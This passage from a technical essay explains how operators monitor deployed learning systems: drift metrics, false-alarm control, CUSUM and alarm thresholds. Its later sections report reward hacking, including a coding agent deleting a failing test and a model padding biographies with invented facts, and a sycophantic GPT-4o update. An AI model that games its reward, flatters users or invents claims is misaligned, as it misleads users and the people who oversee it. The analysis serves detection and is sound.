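Here S is the observation, A is the action, S′ is the next observation and H is entropy. The mutual information, MI, is the amount by which knowing S and A reduces the uncertainty about S′. P is 0 if S and A provide no information about S′, and it cannot exceed 0.5.

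A hypothetical vehicle finds the road blocked half the time. It brakes whenever the road is blocked, and braking always stops it. S, A and S′ each have one bit of entropy, and S and A predict S′ perfectly, so the bipredictability P is 1/3. If the brakes then start to fail half the time, the mutual information drops to 0.31 bits and P to 0.11. But P would still be 1/3 if the vehicle reliably sped up at every obstacle, because bipredictability measures whether actions have predictable results, regardless of whether those results are good.

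The researchers monitor three quantities alongside P. Forward uncertainty, Hf = H(S′ | S, A), is what remains unknown about the outcome once the observation and action are known. Backward uncertainty, Hb = H(S, A | S′), is what remains unknown about the observation and action once the outcome is known. The third is their difference, ΔH = Hf − Hb.

They trained 21 HalfCheetah policies with two common algorithms, SAC (11 policies) and PPO (10), and froze them. They ran each policy in eight trials of 50 episodes, for 168 trials in all. From episode 15 onwards, each trial had one disturbance: noise in the motors (three levels), noise in the observations (two levels), a push on the body (two levels) or 10% stronger gravity. They calculated every metric over windows of 300 steps, starting a new window every 50 steps. A metric counted as detecting the disturbance if it moved more than three standard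 deviations from its average in the first 14 episodes (the three-sigma rule).

| Metric | Disturbances detected | Median delay in windows |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four information metrics | 89.3% | 42 |
| P | 73.2% | 74 |
| Hf | 70.8% | 69 |
| Hb | 69.6% | 75 |
| ΔH | 69.0% | 67 |
| Reward | 44.0% | 184 |

A delay of 42 windows is about two episodes, and 184 windows is about nine.

### Problems with the comparison

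The main result, a 45-percentage-point advantage over reward, comes from comparing four metrics with one. P alone beats reward by 29 points, which is still a large difference if both have the same false-alarm rate. Hafez and colleagues did not establish that the rates are the same, and they acknowledge that they did no dedicated analysis of false alarms on separate undisturbed data.

Using the same three-sigma limit does not equalize false alarm rates. After the disturbance, each trial had room for about 120 non-overlapping windows. If a metric were normally distributed and these windows were independent, it would cross the limit at least once by chance in 28% of trials with no disturbance. At least one of four independent metrics would do so in 73% of such trials. These percentages are only illustrative, since the four metrics are related and the actual windows overlap. But some of the 89.3%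 may well be chance crossings, which would also shorten the median delay.

Recent work on robot monitors confirms that the real false-alarm rate can be far from the nominal limit. *RESCUE* (2026) reports that one monitor set for 5% false alarms on validation data had a rate of 26.5% in the test. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a monitor with fixed limits raised false alarms on 8% to 23% of successful simulated runs, depending on the task set.

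The mismatch matters most for the ten PPO policies, where each information metric alone was about as sensitive as reward and the advantage came from combining them. On the SAC policies, each information metric shifted by about one baseline standard deviation on average, compared with 0.6 for reward.

The reward monitor was also a weak baseline. It averaged the reward over each window and applied one limit throughout the episode, much like the plain mean that Greenberg and Mannor found to perform very poorly on the same simulated robot. The experiment did not include their weighted test or simple statistics of the observations, although Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, found that an episode's average and its similarity to training data were enough to match or beat detectors that use much more computation.

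One of the four metrics, ΔH, may be simpler than it appears. The mutual information cancels out of the definitions, leaving ΔH = H(S′) − H(S, A). Since S′ is the next S, the two have nearly the same entropy over a window, so ΔH is roughly −H(A | S), which is close to the negative of the policy's average entropy. ΔH detected almost as many disturbances as P.

The number of policies behind the results is also unclear. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) describe the same experiment in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* and say they excluded five of the 21 policies from the detection analysis because their rewards were unstable before the disturbance. Yet they report the same percentages and a sample size of 21.

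The study expects a detector to flag every disturbance, even one the policy compensates for by running just as fast, so in some of the cases counted as misses for reward, there may have been no fall in reward to detect. The same paper's experiments with language models suggest that P is not a measure of quality. P correlated significantly with the similarity of successive texts in 29 of 34 test conditions, but with a language-model judge's scores in only 15.

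All 168 trials used one simulated robot, so the detection rates may not apply elsewhere. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) offers a better template for such comparisons, though it too covers only one task, landing a simulated spacecraft. It compares each detector's scores after a disturbance with its scores at the same time steps in clean runs, and reports false positives and delay together. Several of the eight detectors recognised corrupted observations well, but delayed observations and changes in the effects of actions remained difficult to detect. Bipredictability should be good at detecting changes in the effects of actions, but it was not among the detectors tested.

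Greenberg and Mannor's bootstrap works with any statistic, so it would allow a fairer comparison of the weighted reward test and bipredictability. With a few hundred clean episodes per policy, instead of 14, researchers could set both to the same false-alarm rate and compare their delays. An operator could also run both within a single false-alarm limit, as the mixed test does with its components. If reward fell while P stayed steady, that would suggest that the system still responds predictably but earns less, perhaps because of heavier traffic. A change in P with steady reward would be a reason to inspect the sensors and motors.

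## Setting alarm thresholds

Monitors can be compared fairly only at the same false-alarm rate, and an operator who installs one has to choose that rate. The alarm threshold also depends on the tolerance, which is how much worse the outcome may become before the operator finds it unacceptable. The statistical limit is how much evidence the operator requires before raising an alarm. People often confuse the tolerance with the statistical limit because both can appear as a line on the same chart.

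### Tolerance and statistical limit

Suppose the shuttle's operator will tolerate a fall of one point, from 8 to 7. The scores of single trips have a standard deviation of 1.4, and the operator raises an alarm when a day's average is more than three standard deviations below 8. Daily averages vary less when there are more trips, so the limit depends on the size of the service:

| Trips per day | Standard deviation of the daily average | Alarm below |
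|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | 6.1 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 7.4 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 7.94 |

The tolerated level is 7 in every row. With 5 trips a day, a fall to 6.9 is unacceptable but would cause no alarm on most days. With 5,000 trips a day, a fall to 7.9 would usually set off the alarm, even though it is well within the tolerance.

*Process Monitoring*, a textbook chapter on industrial plants, distinguishes specification limits, which describe the plant's desired performance, from control limits, which describe its normal performance. In one example, a factory coats silicon wafers with a film that should be 185 to 235 ångströms thick. The control limits for the average of three wafers are 182.2 and 216.7 ångströms. A sample averaging 184 would therefore cause no alarm even though the film is too thin, and an acceptable sample averaging 220 would trigger one.

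In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas let the operator set the tolerance as an absolute increase in the error rate, a relative increase or a fixed ceiling. The choice matters most for accurate models. If the error rate was 2% in the reference period, an absolute tolerance of 5 percentage points permits 7%, while a relative tolerance of 50% permits only 3%.

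### The three-sigma rule

The three-sigma rule sets alarm limits three standard deviations from the reference average, so a normally distributed metric causes a false alarm in 0.27% of checks. Maghsoodloo explains that the rate is kept this low because false alarms are expensive and disrupt manufacturing.

The average run length is the average number of checks before an alarm. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* gives a formula for each case:

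- nothing has changed: 1/α, where α is the chance of a false alarm at each check
- something has changed: 1/(1 − β), where β is the chance of missing the change at each check

For the three-sigma rule, the first of these is 1/0.0027, or about 370 checks. An operator who checks one metric daily can therefore expect about one false alarm a year. Checking every minute is very different:

- one metric: 1,440 × 0.0027 ≈ 3.9 false alarms a day
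- fifty independent metrics: 50 × 1,440 × 0.0027 ≈ 194 false alarms a day

If successive minutes resemble each other, the average number stays the same, but the alarms come in clusters.

Wider limits reduce false alarms but slow detection. To get one false alarm a year from a metric checked every minute, the operator would have to set the limit at 4.76 standard deviations. After a lasting shift of one standard deviation, that limit takes about eight days on average to raise an alarm, compared with 44 minutes for the three-sigma rule. The calculation also assumes that the metric follows a normal distribution even very far from its average, which few real metrics do.

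Limits also depend on clean reference data. In the wafer example, 2 of the 25 reference samples contained an extreme reading. Keeping them would have widened the control limits to 179.6 and 220.1. However, *Process Monitoring* advises against discarding a sample just because it looks odd. The engineers should first find a specific reason, such as a faulty sensor.

### CUSUM

The three-sigma rule judges each check separately, so it can miss a score that is slightly low every day for a month. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the deviations. To detect a rise, the operator converts each measurement into y, the number of standard deviations above the reference average, and updates a total:

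new C = max(0, old C + y − k)

The alarm goes off when C exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting the allowance k each time stops small chance deviations from building up. Because C cannot fall below zero, a long run of good results does not hide a later decline. To detect a fall in y, the operator reverses its sign.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift the operator wants to detect. The resulting chart detects a shift of that size sooner than any other chart with the same average time between false alarms.

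*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, another textbook chapter, applies CUSUM to 15 simulated measurements with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The reference average is 50 and the standard deviation is 5. After the seventh measurement, the true average rises to about 56.5:

| Measurement | Value | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
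| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

CUSUM raises an alarm at the twelfth measurement, the fifth after the change. The three-sigma rule never raises one, because none of the 15 values reaches 65. The chapter also estimates the new average at 55.2, using the values recorded since C last rose above zero. This estimate is slightly low because C had been above zero since the second measurement, so six of the eleven values predate the change.

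The two textbook chapters give these average run lengths, in checks:

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Three-sigma rule | CUSUM, h = 4 | CUSUM, h = 5 | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 168 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 26.6 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is an alternative that gives recent measurements more weight. In this table, each new average is 20% the latest measurement and 80% the previous average.

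Lowering the CUSUM threshold h from 5 to 4 detects a shift of one standard deviation two checks sooner, but makes false alarms almost three times as frequent. The three-sigma rule detects very large shifts slightly sooner than CUSUM, so operators often run the two together. Individual runs can be much shorter than the average. With an average run length of 370, there is about a 24% chance of a false alarm within the first 100 checks.

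These figures assume independent, normally distributed measurements. For rewards within an episode, an operator could set the limit with Greenberg and Mannor's bootstrap instead.

With the usual k, CUSUM also detects shifts that the operator would tolerate. When h is 5, a lasting shift of only a quarter of a standard deviation sets off the alarm after 139 checks on average. To ignore such shifts, the operator can set k to the largest tolerable shift, so that C tends to grow only when the shift is larger. For the shuttle with 5 trips a day, a tolerance of one point is 1.6 standard deviations, so k would be 1.6.

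### Alarms that stay valid under repeated checks

CUSUM and the three-sigma rule will raise a false alarm if they run for long enough. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a monitor whose probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, however long it runs and however often the operator checks it. The monitor needs the correct answers for at least some cases, but these can arrive late.

An ordinary confidence bound cannot provide this guarantee. The researchers simulated a sequence of outcomes that were positive 60% of the time and calculated a lower bound meant to have a 10% chance of being wrong. The bound was wrong about that often when they checked it once, but when they recalculated it as data arrived, the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

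One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the checks, but this requires much more evidence at each one. The operator could give the first check half of the 10%, the second a quarter, and so on. Alternatively, the shares could shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/i² for the i-th check. With a check after every 25 outcomes, these are the margins below the observed average after 1,000 outcomes:

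- a single check, with no correction: 0.02
- shares proportional to 1/i²: 0.06
- shares that halve each time: 0.11

With halving shares, the margin hardly shrinks as data accumulate, because the evidence required grows about as fast as the data. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds designed to hold at every check simultaneously. It allows for the overlap between successive checks and so gives tighter bounds. Their monitor works as follows:

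1. Calculate an upper bound, U, on the error rate in the reference period.
2. After each new labelled case, calculate a lower bound, L, on the running risk, which is the average expected error since monitoring began.
3. Raise an alarm if L > U + tolerance.

A false alarm is possible only if at least one bound is wrong. If U has at most a 5% chance of being wrong and L has at most a 5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%. This holds even if the data keep changing during monitoring, provided the cases are independent and the measure of error has a fixed maximum.

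Suppose a model made errors on 10% of its reference cases and the margin of uncertainty is 2.5 percentage points, about the margin obtained with 1,000 cases. U, the upper bound on the reference error rate, is then 12.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, L, the lower bound on the running error rate, must exceed 17.5% to cause an alarm. If the true reference rate is 10%, a running error rate of 16% exceeds the tolerance, but the monitor will probably never detect it because a valid lower bound rarely exceeds the true rate. A larger reference sample would bring the alarm threshold closer to 15%.

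In experiments, the monitor raised no alarm for many visible changes. One experiment used distorted images of handwritten digits and a tolerance of 10 percentage points. The only consistently harmful distortion was moving the digits within the image, which was arguably the mildest to a human eye. Another experiment added three levels of fog to photographs and monitored how often a model's list of possible labels included the right one. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, only the thickest fog consistently caused alarms.

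### Adding machine-made labels

Zhang and colleagues extended this monitor to settings where operators can get only a few true labels. In prediction-powered risk monitoring, a judge labels most cases and a small sample of true labels corrects its bias, as in the earlier calculation for language-model judges. The alarm rule stays the same. A good judge makes the estimate less noisy, so the lower bound can cross the threshold sooner. The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the judge is poor, but the alarm can be delayed.

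On the noisy images described earlier, monitoring with true labels alone raised an alarm at about step 800, about 40 steps later than the combined method. The image model could also serve as its own judge. In that version, which measured error differently, the combined method raised an alarm at about step 760 and monitoring with true labels alone did so at about step 790.

In the language-model test described earlier, weighting the judge's labels by their recent usefulness triggered the alarm 19 steps earlier with the weakest judge and 11 steps earlier with GPT-4.1. Even with GPT-4.1, the delay was only about a third shorter than with true labels alone. In runs without a harmful change, false alarms stayed below the permitted 15%.

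Using a judge has a statistical drawback because the bounds have to allow for a wider range of values. An error rate must lie between 0 and 1, but a corrected estimate at a single step can be anywhere from −1 to 2 if the judge's labels have full weight. With an inaccurate judge and a fixed weight, the combined method could be slower than true labels alone, though the version with an adjustable weight performed about as well as true labels.

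Zhang and colleagues also derived an approximate detection delay for a system that is already performing unacceptably when monitoring starts. For true labels alone, if the excess error is small and the settings suit it, their formula reduces to roughly

delay ≈ 2v × log(1/δ) / Δ²

Here Δ is how far the true error rate exceeds the alarm level, v is the variance of the estimate at each step, and δ is the permitted chance of a false alarm. Suppose there is one label per step, the true error rate is 50%, the alarm level is 42% and δ is 20%. The formula gives about 126 steps. Reducing δ to 2% increases this to 306 steps, while keeping δ at 20% and raising the alarm level to 46% increases it to 503. In this example, raising the alarm level by four points delays the alarm more than reducing δ tenfold.

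glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for software that implements the method, simulates 50 weeks of a customer-service assistant. Each week, a judge scores 100 conversations and people check 20 of them. The true hallucination rate, the share of conversations with invented information, stays at 28%, just below a threshold of 30%. Calculating a new confidence interval each week produced false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50. The prediction-powered monitor, set to 70% confidence, raised none. That is a lenient setting, since it permits up to a 30% chance of a false alarm over the whole period.

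### Why a running average reacts slowly

The running risk includes every day since monitoring began, so a long normal period dilutes a recent decline. Suppose a model's error rate is normal for 100 days and then rises by 0.20. After m more days, the running average has risen by

0.20 × m / (100 + m)

This exceeds a tolerance of 0.05 only when m is greater than 33.3, so the average crosses the tolerated level on the 34th bad day. After 365 normal days, it would take 122 bad days. This delay would occur even if the operator knew every error rate exactly, and gathering statistical evidence would add to it.

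A second simulation in the glide tutorial illustrates the problem. The weekly hallucination rate starts climbing after week 15, from 28% towards 63%. It passes the 30% threshold in week 18, but the running average does not pass it until week 25. The monitor raises an alarm in week 38, when the weekly rate is about 55%.

Zhang and colleagues say their method targets persistent degradation, and they cite other methods that track the current error rate. A simpler remedy is to average only the most recent days. The table below assumes 50 labelled cases a day and a normal error rate of 10%. The alarm goes off when the increase exceeds the tolerance of 0.05 by three standard errors, and the last two columns ignore chance variation:

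| Window | Increase needed for an alarm | Error rate rises by 0.20 | Error rate rises by 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.107 | Alarm on day 3 | No alarm |
| 20 days | 0.078 | Alarm on day 8 | Alarm on day 20 |
| 100 days | 0.063 | Alarm on day 32 | Alarm on day 79 |

A short window detects large increases quickly but lacks the data to confirm smaller ones. An operator can run a short and a long window together, but each window adds false alarms. A fixed margin, such as three standard errors, also doesn't limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, because every new window is another chance for one.

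Alternatively, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every observation and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. Recent tests contain no old data to dilute a decline. The guarantee is weaker, ensuring only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ observations. With one observation a day, the operator must set δ to 1/365 to ensure an average of at least a year between false alarms. By the delay formula above, collecting enough evidence then takes about 3.7 times as long as when δ is 20%.

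CUSUM effectively restarts whenever its total returns to zero. After a repair, the operator can start it at h/2 instead of zero, in case the repair failed. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that this shortens the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 checks to 6.35. The average time between false alarms falls only from 465 checks to 430.

### Many metrics at once

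An operator with fifty metrics can divide the permitted false-alarm rate for each by fifty. For the three-sigma rule, this moves each limit to about four standard deviations, and the fifty metrics together cause about as many false alarms as one did before. But a lasting shift of one standard deviation in a single metric takes about 845 checks to detect, up from 44.

This division is stricter than necessary if the metrics tend to move together, as hard brakes and late arrivals do in heavy traffic. The operator could instead resample whole days from the reference period, keeping all the metrics for each day together, and choose a limit that produces an acceptable number of false alarms. It also helps to let only a few metrics raise alarms and use the others to find the cause.

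Some metrics are more informative in combination. *Process Monitoring* gives the example of two connected units in a chemical plant, where the flow into each should equal the flow out. The measured imbalance is 25% for the first unit and −34% for the second, but only 4% for the plant as a whole. A meter on one of the two pipes between the units is probably faulty, because those meters' readings do not enter the overall balance. A shuttle operator could similarly check that the number of passengers who board matches the number who get off.

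The chapter also recommends a lower limit on a metric's variance, because a reading that hardly varies can mean that the sensor has stopped working.

### Seasonal baselines

Many metrics follow a daily or weekly pattern. Suppose the shuttle averages 7.8 points on weekdays and 8.5 at weekends, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group. Pooling all the days gives an average of 8.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.37, so the lower three-sigma limit is 6.9. Separate baselines give limits of 7.2 for weekdays and 7.9 for weekends. A weekend score could fall 1.6 points below the weekend average before causing an alarm with the pooled limit, compared with 0.6 points with the weekend limit.

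Separate baselines require more reference data. A year has only 52 Saturdays, and far fewer rainy ones. If rain has a similar effect on every day of the week, an operator could need less data by estimating the effects of weather and day of the week separately and adding them.

A baseline that updates itself can hide a slow decline. If the shuttle's metric falls by 0.02 points a day and the operator compares each day with the average of the previous thirty, the difference will stay at about 0.3 points. With a standard deviation of 0.2, that is within the three-sigma limit of 0.6, even though the metric falls by two points over 100 days. Comparing each day with a fixed reference period would reveal the decline.

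Seasonal adjustment should usually apply only to the statistical limit. If ice causes more contacts every winter, a seasonal baseline correctly treats the increase as expected, but passengers are still at greater risk. The operator may need to reduce service in winter even though nothing unusual has happened.

### Thresholds weighted by cost

Documentation from SAS, a statistical software company, lists three ways to design a CUSUM. The operator can choose settings to achieve desired average run lengths, desired error probabilities or the best economic result.

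For an economic design, suppose the operator checks a metric once a day and a false alarm costs $500 in inspections. A fault that shifts the metric by one standard deviation occurs about once every 500 days. The average cost per day is roughly

500 / (days between false alarms) + (cost of each faulty day) × (days to detect a fault) / 500

Using the average run lengths given earlier, the results are:

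| Cost of each faulty day | CUSUM, h = 4 | CUSUM, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $4.65 | $3.16 |
| $2,000 | $36.50 | $42.70 |

The more sensitive setting is cheaper when a faulty day costs more than about $470. Estimating that cost is the hardest part, especially if the fault could injure someone.

The metric itself can also account for costs. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow the monitored error to count some mistakes more heavily than others. Suppose a bank considers a missed fraud twenty times as costly as blocking an honest payment. Its filter used to miss 20 frauds and block 200 honest payments in every 10,000 transactions, and now misses 40 and blocks 120. The number of errors has fallen from 220 to 160, which a monitor of plain accuracy would show as an improvement, but the weighted cost has risen from 600 to 920. However, the weighted metric depends heavily on rare, expensive mistakes, so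 the operator needs more labelled cases to estimate it precisely.

### From review to rollback

Different alarm thresholds can trigger different responses. In *Process Monitoring*, a storage tank sends a low-priority alarm when it falls to 15% full and a high-priority alarm at 5%. The chapter calls the outer pair of limits action limits and the inner pair warning limits. A minor alarm might only create a log entry, while a critical one might sound in the control room.

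An operator of a learning-based system can choose among several responses:

| Response | Example for the shuttle | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Staff watch recordings of 20 trips | A few hours of work |
| Restrict | Lower the maximum speed | Slower trips |
| Roll back | Reinstall the previous version | Lost improvements, and old faults return |
| Stop | Take the shuttles out of service | No trips |

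A review takes little effort, so weak evidence of any change, even a tolerable one, is a reasonable trigger for it. A limit of two standard deviations causes a false alarm about every 22 checks, which might be acceptable for a daily metric if each alarm takes only a few hours to review. Before a rollback, the operator would normally want evidence that the decline exceeds the tolerance and that the new version caused it. A rollback will not fix a decline caused by a broken sensor or heavy traffic.

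A severe event can justify acting on less evidence. If a shuttle hits a pedestrian, the operator should stop it at once instead of waiting for a significant change in the contact rate. A threshold may also be tied to a specific claim in a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. Crossing the threshold is then evidence against that claim.

Some factories automate the correction. In the CUSUM example, the estimated average had risen by 5.2 units, so a controller could adjust the machine to lower the average by that amount. This works when engineers know how the adjustment affects the metric. Automatic retraining is riskier because its effect on a policy is much harder to predict, and the new training data could come from a broken sensor.

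### Choosing the tolerance

None of these methods can supply the tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas used 5 or 10 percentage points in their experiments, but an operator has to choose a value based on the consequences of errors. For a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day, a tolerance of 2 percentage points permits 200 more wrong decisions daily. That might be acceptable for film recommendations but not for cancer screening.

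Existing commitments, such as a success rate promised to customers or the performance of the system being replaced, are a better starting point for setting an alarm threshold than the metric's normal variation. If the operator tolerates anything within three standard deviations, the most erratic system gets the widest tolerance.

If the operator monitors a proxy, it also has to translate the tolerance into the proxy's units. Tolerating one extra hard brake per trip makes sense only if the operator has some idea how many additional injuries that implies. Data can help estimate that number, but the operator and regulators must judge how many injuries are acceptable.

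The tolerance also needs a fixed baseline. An operator who compares each new version with the previous one and accepts a loss of one point each time could lose five points over five updates without exceeding the tolerance.

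## Recognising reward-related failure in production data

In a reward-related failure, the recorded reward may stay level or even improve, so a threshold meant to catch a worsening metric raises no alarm, however carefully the operator sets it. To recognise such a failure, the operator has to compare the reward with a second measurement of quality.

### Hacking, overoptimization and stale rewards

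A system can score well while serving its users badly for several reasons. One is reward hacking, as when a coding agent deletes the test that its program fails.

Overoptimization is a matter of degree. An overoptimized policy may still do its task, but less well than it did earlier in training. Gao and colleagues found that larger policies overoptimized about as much as smaller ones, so using a larger policy offers little protection.

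A reward goes stale when the service changes but the reward is not updated. For example, the shuttle's route might gain a stop at a hospital, so that many of its passengers are now unsteady on their feet. The reward has no term for sharp cornering, which hardly mattered before. The shuttle drives exactly as it used to and still earns 8 points a trip, but more passengers fall.

All three failures leave the same signature: the proxy holds steady or rises while an independent measure of quality falls. A measure is independent in this sense if it does not enter the reward and does not share the reward's errors. Once the operator has seen the signature, a few checks can help identify the failure:

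| Failure | What the operator is likely to find | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The highest-scoring runs skip or fake the task | Correct the reward and retrain |
| Overoptimization | An earlier version, tested today, does better on the independent measure | Go back to that version, or train for less time |
| Stale reward | An earlier version, tested today, does just as badly | Redefine the reward |

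The table is a rough guide, because an earlier version may also outperform one that hacks its reward. Developers can slow overoptimization by retraining the reward model on new human feedback, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes an analysis in which the gains shrank with each round of retraining. If the policy is frozen, a new divergence suggests that the reward is outdated or that the system is in an unfamiliar situation where an old flaw now earns reward.

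The independent measure can also fall for unrelated reasons, such as stricter reviewers, so it helps to calculate both measures on the same episodes. The measure with fewer samples usually determines how soon the operator can detect a divergence. A reward model might score 100,000 answers a week while people check 300. With 300 checked answers from each period, a fall in the share of correct answers from 90% to 84% is about 2.2 standard errors. A fall from 90% to 87% would need about 1,100 checked answers from each period to reach the same number of standard errors.

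### Invented facts in biographies

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, produced this kind of divergence on purpose. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to write one-paragraph biographies of famous people. The reward had three main components, each between 0 and 1:

- **Detail:** the number of checkable claims divided by 15, with a maximum of 1.
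- **Correctness:** the share of those claims that the person's Wikipedia article supports.
- **Quality:** a score from a language-model judge.

The researchers trained some models with equal weights and others with double weight on detail. These are the average scores on people who did not appear in training:

| Component | Before training | Equal weights | Double weight on detail |
|---|---|---|---|
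| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

With double weight on detail, the reward rose from 1.26 to 2.42 while correctness fell by half. Judging by the averages, a typical biography probably went from four or five claims, with one supported by the article, to at least fourteen, with one or two supported. The model had learned to pad its text with exact dates, institutions and awards, many of them wrong.

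Padding raised the reward because each extra claim, up to a total of fifteen, adds 2/15, or 0.13. In a biography with one supported claim out of five, an invented sixth lowers correctness only from 0.20 to 0.17. If the article supported all five, the same invention would lower correctness from 1 to 0.83, which outweighs the 0.13 gain. The reward therefore encouraged invention mainly in a model that was already inaccurate.

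Correctness was itself part of the reward, so it was not a fully independent measure. It fell because another component outweighed it, which a log of the total alone would hide. Even the equal-weight total, which the researchers used as their main measure of performance, rose from 0.96 to 1.46. (The absolute correctness scores are probably too low, because the automatic checker saw only the first part of each article and marked anything it could not find there as unsupported.)

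### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, in April 2025, it did not know which component to watch, unlike the researchers in the biography task. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such models on many reward signals, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

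OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its responses were too focused on pleasing users. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

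Before release, OpenAI's evaluations on fixed sets of questions generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although none explicitly reported sycophancy. None of the evaluations in the release process measured sycophancy, even though people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time and the company's guidelines discourage it. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

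The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, as the new reward signal did. Even if the users in the test were different people, the measure had the same bias. If users tend to approve of agreeable answers, training on approval makes answers more agreeable, and a test of approval shows an improvement.

OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A made-up example shows how this can happen. The primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9:

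- approval has a weight of 0.2: frank 0.90, flattering 0.78
- approval has a weight of 0.6: frank 1.10, flattering 1.14

The primary signal prefers the frank answer in both cases, but with the larger weight on approval, training favours flattery.

This explanation was an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI does not estimate how much each change contributed.

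The reward may also have been partly out of date. OpenAI noted that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year before. User approval is presumably a less reliable measure of quality for this kind of advice than for something like a recipe.

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

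### Goblins and gremlins

A reward can also change a model's behaviour without any quality score falling. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how successive models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. They included "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%.

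The overall frequency did not seem alarming, and the counts gave no hint of the cause. After the release of GPT-5.4, the increase was even larger, and this time OpenAI found the cause in three steps:

1. **Slicing.** ChatGPT let users choose a personality for the model. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, so the word was about 78 times as frequent there as in the rest of ChatGPT. A fashion picked up from the internet would probably have spread more evenly.
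2. **Auditing the rewards.** The Nerdy personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the pattern. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training answers to the same task with and without the creature words. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher. It did so in 76.2% of the datasets.
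3. **Testing for spread.** During training, mentions also rose without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion as with them, although the reward applied only when those instructions were present.

OpenAI concludes that the habit spread beyond the setting in which training rewarded it. It also describes a feedback loop in which answers containing the words became examples for later models to imitate. Its staff found many such answers in the training data for GPT-5.5.

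In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, which lowered the count of creature words for GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward and filtered those words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the words.

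### What each monitor could detect

The two cases involved similar sources of evidence:

| Source of evidence | GPT-4o update | Creature words |
|---|---|---|
| Standard evaluations | Generally good | No sharp fall |
| Users | Liked the new version in the A/B test | Complained of overfamiliarity |
| Staff | Some felt the behaviour was off | Noticed the words and reported them |
| Count of the specific behaviour | None before release | Large rise in both words |
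| Slicing by setting | None described | Most mentions came from one personality |
| Audit of reward scores | None described | One reward favoured the words |

In both cases, people noticed the change before any standard evaluation detected it. Their impressions were imprecise, but they did not require anyone to have chosen the right metric in advance. The counts and slices became useful once someone had a suspicion to test. Counting occurrences of "goblin" is easy, but measuring sycophancy requires judging each answer, and a judge trained on people's preferences might also favour agreement.

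An operator could search for unexpected habits automatically by comparing the frequency of every word between two versions. With 50,000 words, the three-sigma rule would flag about 135 words by chance. With enough text, it would also flag many real but trivial changes, so reviewing only the largest increases would make sense. This might have exposed the goblins early, but it would be much less likely to expose sycophancy, which can take many forms.

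### Why a metric used in training is a weak monitor

The A/B test illustrates a more general argument, which is Goodhart's law applied to monitoring:

1. Every metric overrates some kinds of behaviour.
2. Training on a metric makes highly rated behaviour more common, including the behaviour it overrates.
3. The trained policy will therefore show more overrated behaviour than the policy on which the operator first checked the metric.
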